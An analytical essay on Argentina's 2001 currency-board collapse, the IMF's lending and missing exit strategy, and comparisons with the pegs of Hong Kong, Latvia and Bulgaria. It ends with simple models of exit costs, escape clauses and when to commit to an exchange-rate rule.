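In January 2001 the IMF raised its commitment to about $13.7 billion, as part of a package the government advertised as worth $40 billion. Interest rates fell for a few weeks, until the budget turned out to be off course again. The economy minister resigned in early March. His successor proposed spending cuts of about 1 percent of GDP and left office within two weeks, which suggested that Argentine politics could not support even a modest correction.

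De la Rúa then brought back Cavallo. His reputation calmed depositors at first, and Congress gave the government special powers. But Cavallo tried to revive growth with measures that loosened the peg without abandoning it. He announced that the peso would follow an average of the dollar and the euro once the two currencies were equal in value. In June he introduced a subsidy for exporters and a matching charge on importers, which amounted to a devaluation for most trade. People who held pesos learned from these measures that the minister who had created the one-to-one rule was now willing to change it.

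The institutions behind the peg weakened too. Cavallo pressed for the removal of the central bank's president, Pedro Pou, whom investors trusted to protect the currency and the banks. The government changed the central bank's charter so that it could lend without limit against government bonds. The central bank stayed within its old limit that year, but the law no longer required it to. The government also placed $2 billion of bonds with commercial banks and let them count the bonds towards the cash they had to hold, so the reserves built up after 1995 now depended partly on a government close to default.

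In June 2001 the government exchanged about $30 billion of bonds for others with later payment dates, at interest rates almost ten percentage points above those on US government debt. In July, when domestic lenders refused it more credit, it adopted a law requiring a zero deficit and cut federal wages by 13 percent. Provincial governments that could not pay their staff printed small-denomination bonds that circulated like banknotes. The best known, the patacón, came from the province of Buenos Aires, and the federal government issued a version of its own. By the end of December these notes were worth about 26 percent as much as the pesos in circulation. The peg was supposed to stop the state from printing money to cover its deficits, but the notes allowed several governments to do so legally.

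### The run on the banks

Depositors had been withdrawing money since early 2001. De la Torre and colleagues examined the 50 largest banks, which held 98 percent of private deposits, and found that 47 of them had fewer deposits in November 2001 than in December 2000. On average, the banks lost about 34 percent of peso deposits in current and savings accounts and about 40 percent of peso time deposits. Dollar time deposits fell by only 5 percent, and deposits in dollar current and savings accounts grew by almost 25 percent.

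People ran from the peso first, and then from the banks as a whole, because a large devaluation would bankrupt the banks' borrowers. If they had mainly feared for particular banks, the weak ones should have lost the most deposits. But in 2000 and 2001, differences in banks' condition accounted for less than 4 percent of what a statistical model could explain about changes in peso deposits, down from 19 percent before the crisis.

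The IMF increased its commitment again in September, to $22 billion. By late November depositors were withdrawing more than a billion dollars a day, and the banks had lost about 20 percent of their deposits since January. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals and transfers abroad. Argentines could still move money between accounts, so they called the measure the *corralito*, or little fence. Four days later the IMF announced that it could not complete its review of the programme, which cut off its lending. It did not agree a new programme with Argentina until about a year later.

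### Default and forced conversion

Protests against the freeze and the government's economic policies spread, and on 19 December de la Rúa declared a state of emergency. Cavallo and de la Rúa soon resigned, and several presidents followed in rapid succession. One announced a partial default on the foreign debt on 23 December, and another, Eduardo Duhalde, ended convertibility in early January. He fixed a rate of 1.40 pesos to the dollar for foreign trade and let the market set the rate for everything else.

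The government then converted dollar bank loans into pesos at one peso to the dollar and dollar deposits at 1.40, and it extended the freeze on time deposits. A borrower who owed $10,000 now owed 10,000 pesos, while a saver who had deposited $10,000 now had a claim to 14,000 pesos, worth about $4,100 at the late 2002 exchange rate before an adjustment for inflation. Borrowers escaped most of the devaluation, savers took a large loss, and banks owed depositors more than borrowers owed them. The state had just defaulted on its own debts, but it promised to fill the gap with bonds, which one estimate put at 14.6 billion pesos.

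By the end of 2002 the dollar cost 3.4 pesos. Output fell by 10.9 percent that year and was nearly 20 percent below its 1998 level. Unemployment rose above 20 percent, and poverty increased sharply. Most countries that left gold in 1931 had begun to recover within about a year, but few of them had to undo as many domestic contracts written in a foreign currency as Argentina did.

### The missing exit strategy

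In August 1999, IMF staff warned management that leaving the peg would be "extremely difficult, if not chaotic". A task force then wrote more than 40 papers on Argentina over two and a half years. One, from the summer of 2001, predicted default, the end of the peg, a collapse in output and political upheaval, and advised against freezing deposits. The IMF did not share these papers with the Argentine government and showed few of them to its own Executive Board, which represents the member countries and approves loans.

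The evaluators accept that the IMF had grounds for lending in January 2001, because Argentina had acted decisively in 1995 and any alternative would have been very costly. In their view, the critical error was to take a known risk without deciding what to do if it went wrong. When Board members asked about an exit strategy, the managing director replied that he was thinking about one but preferred not to discuss it there. The IMF's papers were mostly about which exchange rate system should replace the peg, and until December they contained little about the practical steps the IMF and the government would have to take.

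Without such a plan, each decision was a choice between more money and immediate collapse. In May the IMF paid out another $1.2 billion even though Argentina had missed every budget target for the first quarter. Before the September decision, senior staff put the chance of success at 20 to 30 percent at most, and a clear majority of those at the meeting opposed going ahead. Management recommended the loan anyway, and two members of the Board abstained, which is rare.

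The evaluation recommends that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules" at the outset of a crisis, which are criteria for judging whether a strategy is working and when to change it. The January loan already provided a basis for such a rule, because its figures assumed that Argentina would be borrowing from private lenders again after the first quarter. IMF staff also wrote in a memo that the whole strategy should be reconsidered if the economy stagnated for six months, but management never adopted that test. If the IMF had agreed to stop unless private lending resumed, it would have faced the decision in May, when the banks still held most of the money they later lost.

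Agreeing on such a rule openly would have been hard. If depositors know that support ends when reserves fall to a certain level, they have reason to withdraw their money before then, which drains reserves further. Keeping the rule secret avoids this, but then hardly anyone can insist that it be followed. In 2001, IMF management secretly obtained a promise from the government to discuss alternatives if reserves fell below a threshold set just above what Argentina owed the fund. The Board did not know of the promise when it approved the September loan. A test based on whether a government has met its budget targets or regained access to credit would be safer to publish, because depositors cannot quickly trigger it by withdrawing money. They could still anticipate the end of support, so such a rule also needs a prepared exit and money set aside to pay for it.

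### Rival explanations

Economists began to argue about the cause during the crisis. *Argentina's Financial Crisis* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2002) summarises the main positions. Michael Mussa, the IMF's chief economist until 2001, blamed the government's "chronic inability" to run a responsible fiscal policy. Guillermo Calvo, Alejandro Izquierdo and Ernesto Talvi blamed a sudden stop in foreign lending after Russia's default. They argued that the stop made the peso overvalued and created the budget problem, because Argentina traded little and owed a great deal in dollars. Martin Feldstein blamed an overvalued exchange rate, which Argentina could not easily correct, and too much foreign debt.

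Mussa's best evidence is that public debt rose from 28 to 38 percent of GDP between 1992 and 1997, even though the economy grew by about 4.5 percent a year on average, including the slump of 1995. A government that could not print money needed to reduce its debt in good years so that it could borrow in bad ones. Calvo and his co-authors can reply that the debt ratio rose more than twice as fast once growth stopped, by about ten percentage points in the two years after 1997, as much as in the previous five.

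Guillermo Perry and Luis Servén found that the sudden stop in foreign lending hurt Argentina less in 1999 than it hurt other Latin American countries. The sharp reversal came in 2000 and 2001, and they trace it mainly to causes inside Argentina. The shock from Russia therefore helps explain why the recession began, but not why it ended in collapse when most of the region recovered.

Overvaluation is the hardest of these causes to measure. In the spring of 2000, three investment banks estimated that the peso was overvalued by 7 to 17 percent, while Perry and Servén put the figure for that year at about 50 percent. Still, there is little doubt that the peso was overvalued, since the dollar had risen, Brazil's currency had fallen and Argentina was in its second year of recession.

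These accounts conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Mussa takes the peg and the shocks as given, and a deficit that was irresponsible under the peg might have been manageable with a floating currency and peso debt. The evaluators similarly attribute the weakness to the combination of the peg and loose budgets. Budget surpluses in the 1990s would have let the government borrow through the recession, and might have let it hold out until the dollar fell again. But they would not have lowered the peso or removed the dollar debts of households and firms. I think the peg was the main reason Argentina needed so long to adjust, and fiscal policy was the main reason it could not keep borrowing for that long.

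Steve Hanke and Kurt Schuler, staunch defenders of currency boards, ask in *What went wrong in Argentina?* (2002) whether the country had an orthodox one. If it did not, its collapse counts against Argentina's version more than against currency boards in general, some of which have survived similar shocks. The Convertibility Law let the central bank back a limited share of its pesos with the government's own bonds, and the changes of 2001 removed the limit. But the central bank did not exceed the old limit in 2001, so excess money creation under the new charter cannot explain the run. A stricter board would have had the same overvalued exchange rate, dollar debts and budget, with less room to help troubled banks.

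### Would leaving earlier have cost less?

The least damaging time to float the peso looks like 1996 or 1997, though this is a counterfactual and the evidence is indirect. Markets then expected little change in the exchange rate, and foreign money was still arriving. The shocks of 1998 would have pushed a floating peso down gradually, and borrowers would have had a reason to avoid dollar debts in the meantime. Even so, many contracts were already in dollars, and a small fall could have caused panic because Argentines remembered hyperinflation.

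By 1999 floating the peso had become much more dangerous. It would have corrected the exchange rate, but peso savers would have rushed into dollars, the peso would have fallen further than trade required, and borrowers who earned pesos but owed dollars would have defaulted. De la Torre and colleagues point to Ecuador, which had similar dollar debts when it floated its currency in 1999. The falling currency bankrupted borrowers there, and their bankruptcies drove it down further.

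Ecuador is the main evidence for adopting the dollar outright. When its government announced the change in January 2000, the run on deposits stopped, even though the government was in default and many large banks were insolvent. Argentina's banks were in far better condition at the time. In their 2002 draft, de la Torre and colleagues argued that dollarization before 2001 would probably have prevented Argentina's bank run and made the crisis much smaller. One country's experience is weak evidence for that, particularly since Ecuador dollarized after its currency had fallen a long way, while Argentina would have done so at an overvalued rate.

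The same authors were more guarded in a 2003 paper nine months later. They still held that early dollarization might have averted the run, but stressed that wages and prices would have gone on falling for years. Dollarization would not have balanced the budget either, so provinces short of cash would probably have printed their own notes anyway. The authors preferred that the government keep existing loans and deposits in dollars, and combine the peso and the provincial notes into a new currency for wages, prices and everyday payments. Savers would have had less reason to run, and because the new currency could have floated, real wages could have adjusted without years of deflation.

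Borrowers who earned the new currency would still have struggled to repay dollar debts, and some banks would have failed. The plan also depended on people accepting a new currency from a government close to default. They might have, since Argentines kept using pesos and provincial notes for everyday payments throughout the crisis, even while they moved their savings into dollars.

The case for leaving the peg earlier in 2001 is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. Foreign reserves fell by more than $10 billion that year despite the IMF's loans, and the banks exchanged much of their cash for bonds on which the government then defaulted. The evaluators conclude that the money spent defending the peg could have reduced the cost of leaving it.

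## Pegs that held: Hong Kong, Latvia and Bulgaria

Latvia kept its currency fixed to the euro through a slump in 2008–09 that was deeper than Argentina's. Hong Kong has fixed its dollar to the US dollar since 1983, and Bulgaria ran a currency board from 1997 until it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. Rigidity alone therefore cannot explain why Argentina's peg collapsed. These three governments had ways to maintain their pegs that Argentina lacked, though their people sometimes suffered badly as a result.

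### Hong Kong's link to the US dollar

In September 1983, while Britain and China were negotiating over Hong Kong's future, the floating Hong Kong dollar fell to about 9.60 to the US dollar. On 17 October the government fixed the rate at 7.80. The commercial banks that issue Hong Kong's notes had to hand over US dollars at that rate for every new note.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which runs the link, explains in *How Does the LERS Work?* that it works mainly through interest rates. The HKMA holds US dollar assets worth at least the whole monetary base, which includes banknotes and the balances that banks keep with the HKMA. When people sell Hong Kong dollars heavily, banks buy US dollars from the HKMA and pay from those balances. Banks then have less cash to lend one another, so interest rates rise. Higher rates encourage people to hold Hong Kong dollars and make it more expensive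 to borrow them to bet on a devaluation. An inflow of money has the opposite effect.

After Thailand floated its currency in July 1997, speculators attacked the Hong Kong dollar too. The HKMA counts four rounds of attack before September 1998. In October 1997 the overnight interest rate briefly reached 280 percent a year. At that rate, borrowing Hong Kong dollars for a week costs more than 5 percent, so a speculator needs a large devaluation very soon to make a profit.

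High interest rates also push down share prices, so speculators bet against the stock market as well as the currency. That way, they could make money on shares even if the peg held. In August 1998 the government responded by buying about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) of shares in two weeks. The attack failed, and the government later sold the shares at a profit. The rules of a currency board didn't call for this, so the government was using discretion in the stock market to defend a rigid promise about the currency. It could afford to because it had large savings and roughly US$90 billion in foreign reserves.

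In September 1998 the HKMA strengthened its commitment to the peg by explicitly promising to convert banks' balances into US dollars at a fixed rate. It also made it easier for banks to borrow overnight against its own securities, so that an outflow would raise interest rates less.

Until May 2005, the HKMA had made no promise about how far the Hong Kong dollar could rise. That month it undertook to buy US dollars at HK$7.75 and began moving its weaker limit to HK$7.85, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong 2006*. The HKMA has since had to keep the rate between the two.

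### The link in 2025 and 2026

The Hong Kong dollar reached both limits in 2025. In early May money flowed in, partly to buy shares, and the currency rose to 7.75. HKMA (2025) reports that the monetary authority sold HK$129.4 billion in four operations, which raised the banks' balances to HK$174.1 billion. Interbank interest rates dropped, so investors could borrow Hong Kong dollars cheaply and sell them for US dollars, which earned more interest. Their selling took the currency to 7.85 by late June.

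The HKMA then bought HK$119.9 billion in twelve operations between late June and mid-August. By the end of August, the banks' balances had fallen to HK$54.1 billion and interbank rates had risen again. The HKMA had withdrawn about 93 percent of the money it created in May without having to choose an interest rate or rely on trust in its judgment.

The HKMA's foreign reserves rose from US$426.0 billion in October 2025 to US$440.5 billion a year later, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *香港10月底外汇储备为4405亿美元* (2026). The later figure was over five times the currency in circulation, but only about 36 percent of the Hong Kong dollar money supply, which includes bank deposits. The assets set aside to back the monetary base were worth 112 percent of it, according to the financial site 金融界's *香港金管局：截至10月底外汇基金总资产增至43293亿港元* (2026). The base grew by 0.2 percent in October 2026, mainly because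 of accounting gains on the HKMA's own bills and an increase in banknotes.

The HKMA can always meet its promise if it sells US dollars only for money it has issued. Hong Kong's banks are more exposed, because they owe depositors far more Hong Kong dollars than they hold in cash. Argentina's central bank still had foreign reserves in December 2001, when a run on the banks forced the government to freeze deposits.

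### Why Latvia refused to devalue

Latvia's crisis followed a boom that the peg had helped create. Output grew by about 10 percent a year from 2005 to 2007. The fixed rate gave Latvians low interest rates, and Swedish and other Nordic banks lent freely. The current account deficit, roughly what the country has to finance from abroad, exceeded 20 percent of GDP. House prices began to fall in 2007. When the US bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a run began on Parex, Latvia's second-largest bank.

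*Latvia*, Griffiths and John's IMF account of the crisis, reports that Parex lost a quarter of its deposits. By late November the central bank's reserves had fallen towards the value of the monetary base and covered less than a third of the country's short-term foreign debt.

Latvia's government wanted to adopt the euro, and it feared what devaluation would do to borrowers. Foreign-currency loans, mostly in euros, made up almost 90 percent of private loans and were worth 87.5 percent of GDP. A 15 percent fall in the Latvian currency, the lat, would have added about 15 percent of GDP to these debts in lats. The IMF wanted to consider letting the lat move by 15 percent either way, or adopting the euro early at a lower exchange rate. The EU ruled out immediate entry to the euro, and Latvia insisted on keeping the peg.

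In December 2008 lenders announced a €7.5 billion package for Latvia, more than 30 percent of its GDP. No earlier IMF programme had been so large relative to the borrower's economy. The EU promised €3.1 billion, Nordic countries €1.8 billion, the IMF €1.7 billion, the World Bank €0.4 billion and others the rest. Latvia drew only €4.1 billion and never used the Nordic money. The unused part probably helped, since depositors have less reason to run when they can see money is available.

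### Internal devaluation

Latvia now had to lower its wages and prices instead of its exchange rate, a process economists call internal devaluation. It also had to reduce its budget deficit during a slump, through tax increases and spending cuts that came to about 15 percent of GDP over three years. A rushed budget in June 2009 cut pensions and lowered teachers' pay to near the minimum wage. The Constitutional Court later reversed the pension cuts.

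Latvia's government fell in February 2009, and its successor put off the hardest budget decisions until after local elections in June. Overnight interest rates passed 30 percent that month as traders bet on devaluation. Parliament then passed the budget, the EU and the IMF paid out another €1.4 billion, and the pressure eased. The figures below are from Griffiths and John.

| Year | Growth in output (%) | Unemployment (%) | Public debt (% of GDP) | Current account (% of GDP) | Reserves (€ billion) |
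|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 7.8 | −22.4 | 3.8 |
| 2008 | −3.3 | 7.8 | 17.2 | −13.2 | 3.6 |
| 2009 | −17.7 | 17.3 | 32.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 2010 | −0.3 | 19.0 | 39.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 2011 | 5.5 | 15.6 | 37.8 | −1.2 | 4.9 |

Latvia's output fell by 25 percent from peak to trough. Wages fell by about 8 percent in the two years to December 2010, a small part of what workers had gained in the boom, when average wages rose by 20 to 30 percent a year, according to the IMF's *Latvia's Economic Potential Recovery and Reforms* (2013). Prices fell by only about 4 percent. Labour costs per unit of output fell by around 20 percent, because firms also dismissed many workers and produced more per remaining worker.

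Keeping the peg did not spare borrowers either, because their incomes fell while their debts stayed the same. The share of loans in serious arrears rose from 3.6 percent in 2008 to 19 percent in 2010. The foreign banks accepted losses and put more capital into their Latvian subsidiaries. Valdis Dombrovskis, who became prime minister in March 2009, stayed in office after elections in 2010 and 2011. Latvia adopted the euro in January 2014.

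### Would devaluation have cost Latvia less?

Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, had expected the peg to fail or to require a long and painful adjustment. In 2012, he accepted in VoxEU's *Lessons from Latvia* that the policy had succeeded by some definition. He wrote that "we shall never know" whether a floating currency and slower budget cuts would have been less painful.

Weisbrot (2012), in *Wrong Lessons from Latvia for the Eurozone*, thought other countries' experience gave a good enough answer. Countries that devalued in a crisis lost about 4.5 percent of GDP on average, while Latvia lost 24 percent. Three years after devaluing, their output averaged 6.5 percent above its earlier level, whereas Latvia's was 21.5 percent below its earlier level three years after its recession began.

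The three-year comparison counts from the devaluation in the other countries but from the start of the recession in Latvia. It therefore leaves out Argentina's losses during the more than three years of recession before it devalued. Latvia also had to adjust during a world recession, when a cheaper currency would have raised exports less than usual. Blanchard notes that Latvia's output was already 10 percent below its peak by the end of 2008, before most of the budget cuts.

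The disagreement is largely about how much Latvia could have kept producing without the boom. In *Boom, Bust, Recovery*, Blanchard, Griffiths and Gruss (2013) conclude that the economy was back on a strong footing, and they call the recovery "largely complete" in a passage quoted in Hugh's *As Good As It Gets In Latvia?* (2014). Yet output in 2013 was about 8 percent below its 2007 level, based on the yearly growth rates in the table and in *How Great Is Latvia's Success Story?*. Both statements can be true if the 2007 level depended on a property bubble. In that case, no exchange rate policy could have preserved that level, and Weisbrot's 24 percent overstates the cost of the peg. Even so, 19 percent unemployment did harm. Blanchard, Griffiths and Gruss all worked at the IMF, which had lent Latvia the money, although Blanchard was sceptical at first.

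*Paul Krugman's Baltic Bust* (Steil and Walker, 2013) compares Latvia with Iceland, whose currency lost half its value against the euro in 2008. Iceland's output had done no better than Latvia's since late 2007. Estonia kept its peg and then adopted the euro, and its output had done much better than either country's. This weakens the claim that devaluation reliably brings a faster recovery. But Iceland's three largest banks had failed at the same time, so its experience is a poor guide to what a devaluation with generous foreign support would have done in Latvia.

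Weisbrot also doubts that internal devaluation produced the recovery, because trade did not add to growth. Griffiths and John say that exports led the recovery at first. Their figures fit both claims. Exports grew by more than 11 percent a year in 2010 and 2011, but imports grew too, and net trade subtracted 0.2 percentage points from growth in 2010 and 4.7 in 2011. The economist Dani Rodrik, summarised in Bruegel's *Blogs review*, pointed out that most wage cuts were in the public sector, where they do little for exporters. Latvia's consumer prices, relative to those of its trading partners, were almost the same in 2010 as in 2008.

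Since most loans were in euros, a sudden devaluation in late 2008 could easily have been as harmful as keeping the peg. Weisbrot raises a better alternative, a devaluation with the same lenders paying to manage the losses, but nobody tried it. He suspects that the Swedish banks, which would have lost money on their Latvian loans, might have blocked it.

Latvia's success also owed something to flexibility. Blanchard and colleagues credit departures from strict currency board rules with preventing an even larger fall in output. During the run on Parex, for instance, the central bank lowered the reserves banks had to hold, which left them more cash to pay depositors.

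### Bulgaria's exit into the euro

Bulgaria adopted its currency board during an economic collapse. *From Hyperinflation to the Euro* (Enoch and Gulde, 2025) reports that by 1996 borrowers had stopped repaying more than 60 percent of loans. Public debt rose above 120 percent of GDP, and in March 1997 annual inflation was over 2,000 percent. The government and the IMF backed a currency board that month, and the law creating it took effect on 1 July, according to BTA's *Bulgaria in the Eurozone* (2025). The board pegged the lev to the German mark and later to the euro.

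Inflation fell to 22 percent by 1998, and output grew by 3.5 percent that year after falling by 10.9 percent in 1996 and 6.9 percent in 1997. Even with the board in place, Bulgaria had a boom like Latvia's soon after it joined the EU in 2007, with double-digit inflation and a current account deficit above 20 percent of GDP. It also had a banking crisis in 2014. But governments kept borrowing low, and public debt was 23 percent of GDP in early 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *How Bulgaria became Europe's most prepared nation*.

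On 1 January 2026 Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro at the rate the currency board had defended. It could announce this exit years ahead without setting off the capital flight that a planned devaluation would cause, because lev holders would receive the same number of euros as before. Few contracts were at risk either, since about 70 percent of government debt and much company debt was already in euros, according to the ECB.

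Joining the euro also removed two weaknesses of the currency board. Bulgaria's central bank governor now votes on the interest rates that apply there, and the Croatian National Bank's *Bulgaria introduces the euro* explains that Bulgarian banks can take part in the European Central Bank's lending operations. In return, Bulgaria gave up its remaining ability to devalue.

But a government cannot enter the euro whenever it likes. Bulgaria had to carry out anti-corruption and banking reforms and bring inflation below a limit, and it adopted the euro 19 years after joining the EU. Its government fell over the 2026 budget shortly before the changeover, and parliament rushed through a three-month stopgap budget in December, as bne IntelliNews' *Bulgaria becomes 21st eurozone member* reports. The country still switched on schedule. Many Bulgarians were sorry to lose the lev, and five months after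 the switch Central Banking's *Bulgarian lessons from entering the eurozone* (2026) called the country's membership "uneasy".

### What the three had in common

| | Hong Kong | Latvia | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | About US$90 billion in 1998, US$440.5 billion in 2026 | Close to the monetary base in late 2008 | Full cover of the monetary base under the board |
| Fiscal room | Large savings, almost no debt | Debt of 8 percent of GDP in 2007 | Debt above 120 percent of GDP in the 1990s crisis, 23 percent by 2025 |
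| Wages and prices | Prices fell by roughly 15 percent from 1998 to 2004 | Wages fell by 8 percent, prices by 4 percent | Inflation fell from double digits to under 2.5 percent by 2009 |
| Political consent | Residents could not vote the government out | Voters returned the prime minister twice | Strong public support |
| Outside lenders | Not needed | €7.5 billion promised, €4.1 billion drawn | IMF support in 1997 |
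| Destination | None | The euro, 2014 | The euro, 2026 |

No country had all six advantages. Hong Kong had no planned destination and no outside lender, but its savings were large enough to make up for both. Latvia's reserves were thin, so it depended on low public debt and foreign help. Bulgaria began with heavy debt but reduced it during calmer years, whereas Argentina had let its debt rise in its own calmer years. By 2001 Argentina had little fiscal room left and no agreed destination, and its lenders were losing confidence.

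Political consent can run out. Blanchard observed that Latvia's large early budget cuts passed fairly easily, but much smaller cuts in the 2011 budget met stiff resistance. Many Latvians also had a reason to accept hardship, which they saw as a return to normal after an unusual boom and as the way into the euro. In Hong Kong, as in Britain before 1821, the people hurt by deflation had little power to change the policy.

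All three governments also combined a fixed exchange rate with flexibility elsewhere. Hong Kong bought shares, Latvia relaxed its banking rules, and Enoch and Gulde write that Bulgaria's currency board had enough flexibility to keep the banks stable. None of this discretion made people doubt the exchange rate.

### Survival and welfare

A peg can survive while the people under it do badly. After 1998 Hong Kong had more than five years of falling prices. House prices fell by over 60 percent between 1997 and 2003, leaving many owners with mortgages larger than the value of their homes, and unemployment rose from about 2 percent to more than 8 percent. The Asian crisis and the SARS epidemic of 2003 caused part of this, but a floating currency would have softened the downturn by depreciating.

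Weisbrot estimates that emigration cut Latvia's labour force by about 10 percent, and Paul Krugman argued that it accounted for much of the later fall in unemployment. Bakker (2018) found that employment rates in the Baltic countries had returned to pre-crisis levels and that income per head was well above them. The recovery was real for those who stayed, but figures per head leave out the people who had to leave. Nearly a million of Bulgaria's 8.5 million people also emigrated in the decades after it adopted the board, though higher wages elsewhere in Europe would have attracted many of them under any exchange rate.

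Studying only survivors can make their advantages look decisive. In early 2000 Argentina also had a popular peg, ample reserves, mostly foreign-owned banks, falling prices and IMF support. It had survived the run of 1995, and an observer might well have listed it with Hong Kong. Latvia, by contrast, looked likely to fail. IR's *Latvia's fifteen minutes of fame* reports that Krugman called the country the new Argentina in the winter of 2008–09. If parliament had rejected the budget in June 2009, the lenders might have withheld their money while overnight rates were above 30 percent, and the peg might have broken.

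## When a higher cost of exit helps and when it hurts

Argentina and Latvia expected ruinous losses if they devalued. This gave both governments a strong reason to keep their pegs, but not the money or political support to do so. A higher exit cost discourages a government from breaking a promise it could keep. If the government has to break the promise anyway, the same cost adds to the damage.

In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) consider a government that may still devalue after a bad shock, when keeping the rate would cost more than changing it. They argue that the cost of going back on a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one, and that it helps explain why many countries with high inflation have not adopted the dollar. Other economists had put more weight on seigniorage, the revenue a government earns by issuing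 its own money.

### Breaches by choice and breaches by necessity

Most research on credibility assumes that governments default or devalue by choice, when they could have kept their promise, so the remedy is to make breaking it more painful. Neut and Velasco (2004), in *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?*, add the possibility that a shock leaves the government no choice, in which case no penalty can deter the breach. If the breach costs the country money as well as embarrassing the policymaker, a harsher penalty can make everyone poorer.

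This example uses invented numbers to compare the two effects. Suppose any breach of a promise does harm of 10. With probability q, the party that made the promise cannot avoid a breach. Otherwise, it is tempted by a gain G from a breach, equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, and gives in if G is greater than the exit cost C. The loss from a breach is 10 + C, minus any gain. Since no gain exceeds the harm, it would be best if the party resisted every temptation.

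The party gives in to a share (10 − C)/10 of its temptations. The gain in those cases averages (10 + C)/2, which leaves an average loss of (10 + C)/2. Multiplying the two gives (100 − C²)/20, so

expected loss = (1 − q)(100 − C²)/20 + q(10 + C), for C up to 10

With no exit cost, the expected loss is 5 + 5q. With an exit cost of 10, the party never gives in to temptation, and the expected loss is 20q. The rigid promise is better only if q is below one third. Raising the exit cost above 10 deters no more breaches and makes the unavoidable ones worse.

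An escape clause could keep the exit cost at 10 for ordinary breaches but waive it for unavoidable ones. The expected loss would then fall to 10q, half that of the rigid promise. But the party may be able to pass off some temptations as emergencies. If it can do this with a fraction f of them, it gives in to those at no exit cost, and the expected loss rises by 5(1 − q)f. The clause then has a lower expected loss than the rigid promise only if f is less than 2q/(1 − q).

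| Arrangement | Expected loss, q = 0.05 | Expected loss, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exit cost | 5.25 | 7.00 |
| Exit cost of 5 | 4.31 | 8.25 |
| Exit cost of 10 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| Exit cost of 20 | 1.50 | 12.00 |
| Exit cost of 10, waived for real emergencies | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| The same, if 30 percent of temptations pass as emergencies | 1.93 | 4.90 |

When unavoidable breaches are rare, the rigid promise does very well and the escape clause adds little. At q = 0.05, the clause is worse than the rigid promise once more than about 10.5 percent of temptations can be passed off as emergencies. At q = 0.4, the clause is better even if all temptations can be, because it then works exactly like a promise with no exit cost, which does better than the rigid one.

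An exit cost of 5 is worse than both extremes when q is 0.4, because the party still gives in to half its temptations and every breach costs more. A middling exit cost is never the best choice in this example, though that depends on all gains from 0 to 10 being equally likely.

Most importantly, the example leaves out expectations, treating q and the temptations as fixed whatever people believe. In Obstfeld's model, the fear of a breach can bring one about. A higher exit cost might therefore reassure people and prevent more breaches than the formula implies. It might also cause breaches if people already doubt the promise and rush to protect themselves, as Argentina's depositors did.

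The example also leaves out the benefits people get from trusting a promise while it lasts, such as cheaper loans, and the harm they may suffer when a government keeps it through a slump, as in Latvia. It fixes the harm of a breach at 10, whereas in Argentina the harm grew as people signed more contracts in dollars. Finally, governments can seldom draw a sharp line between a breach they could not avoid and one they could have avoided only with great hardship.

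### When toughness makes a promise less believable

People cannot see how strongly a policymaker is committed to a peg, so they judge by what the policymaker does. Masson and Drazen (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, show that a government can lose credibility by accepting hardship to defend its currency, although economists had generally concluded that this builds credibility. The policymaker in their model keeps the peg in good times but devalues if unemployment gets too high. If unemployment persists from one period to the next, a tough policy now leaves more people out of work later, which makes a later devaluation more likely.

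Suppose a government devalues once unemployment passes 12 percent, and next year's shock will add between 0 and 5 percentage points, with every amount equally likely. If the government defends the peg this year and unemployment stands at 10 percent, the chance of a devaluation next year is 60 percent. If it devalues this year and unemployment drops to 8 percent, the chance of another devaluation next year is only 20 percent. Defending the peg may also convince people that the government can tolerate more unemployment than they thought. But they would have to raise their estimate of its limit from 12 to 14 percent to put the chance of a devaluation next year at the same 20 percent.

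Masson and Drazen tested their idea on the gap between French and German interest rates, which tends to widen when investors expect the franc to fall. They found support for it, though one pair of countries is a narrow test. The idea fits what happened to the franc, which France defended successfully in September 1992 but which faced another attack in July 1993.

Latvia's case fits less well. The pressure on its currency eased after parliament passed a harsh budget in June 2009, during a slump. But the budget also brought in more money from the EU and the IMF, so Latvia could afford to continue its tough policies. Britain had no such help in September 1992, and traders knew that its homeowners could not bear high interest rates for long.

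Neut and Velasco reach a related conclusion about government debt. A government can reduce its temptation to inflate its debt away by appointing a policymaker who strongly dislikes inflation, linking the debt to prices, or borrowing in foreign currency. In their model, each of these policies may make a promise to repay in full less believable, and for some parameter values it also leaves the country worse off.

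Argentina owed dollars, so it could not inflate away part of its debt after a bad shock, as a government that owes its own currency can. That should have reassured its lenders, but it also meant that Argentina had to repay in full or default. A fall in the peso would have made the debt much larger relative to the economy, so lenders who feared one charged higher interest, which made default more likely.

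This conclusion assumes that unavoidable crises can happen and are expensive. When such crises are very unlikely, the older advice still holds, and a government becomes more credible by making a breach more painful for itself.

### Waiting to commit

A government must also decide when to bind itself. In most models, it chooses between a rule and discretion once and for all. In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter 1995), it can decide again every year. If it keeps its discretion, it can still commit later, but once it commits it cannot go back. Waiting therefore has an option value, as it does for a firm considering whether to build a factory it could never resell.

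In their numerical example, the only rule available is zero inflation, which prevents the government from responding to shocks. The typical yearly shock is about 1 percent of output, and output is normally 1 percent below its best level. Each year the government sees the shock before it decides whether to commit. If it had to choose permanently between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule after almost any shock. If it can wait, it commits only when the shock is between −1.02 and 1.02 percent, and it prefers discretion the remaining 30.1 percent of the time.

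This preference arises partly because discretion helps in a bad year. If the government compared only the current year's losses, it would prefer discretion when the shock was larger than about 1.22 percent in either direction. The option of committing later lowers that threshold to 1.02 percent.

The government does not wait long in this example, since the chance that it goes five years without committing is only about 0.25 percent. More uncertainty makes it wait longer. If the variance of the shocks rises by 10 percent, the chance of a five-year wait more than doubles, to 0.55 percent. Haubrich and Ritter assume that each year's shock is unrelated to the last, which keeps the delays short. A real crisis can last for years, and a government might put off committing throughout.

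Pegging a currency during a crisis is sometimes better than waiting. Argentina did so in 1991 and Bulgaria in 1997. Their central banks had let inflation run out of control, so the two countries lost little by giving up the freedom to set their own monetary policy.

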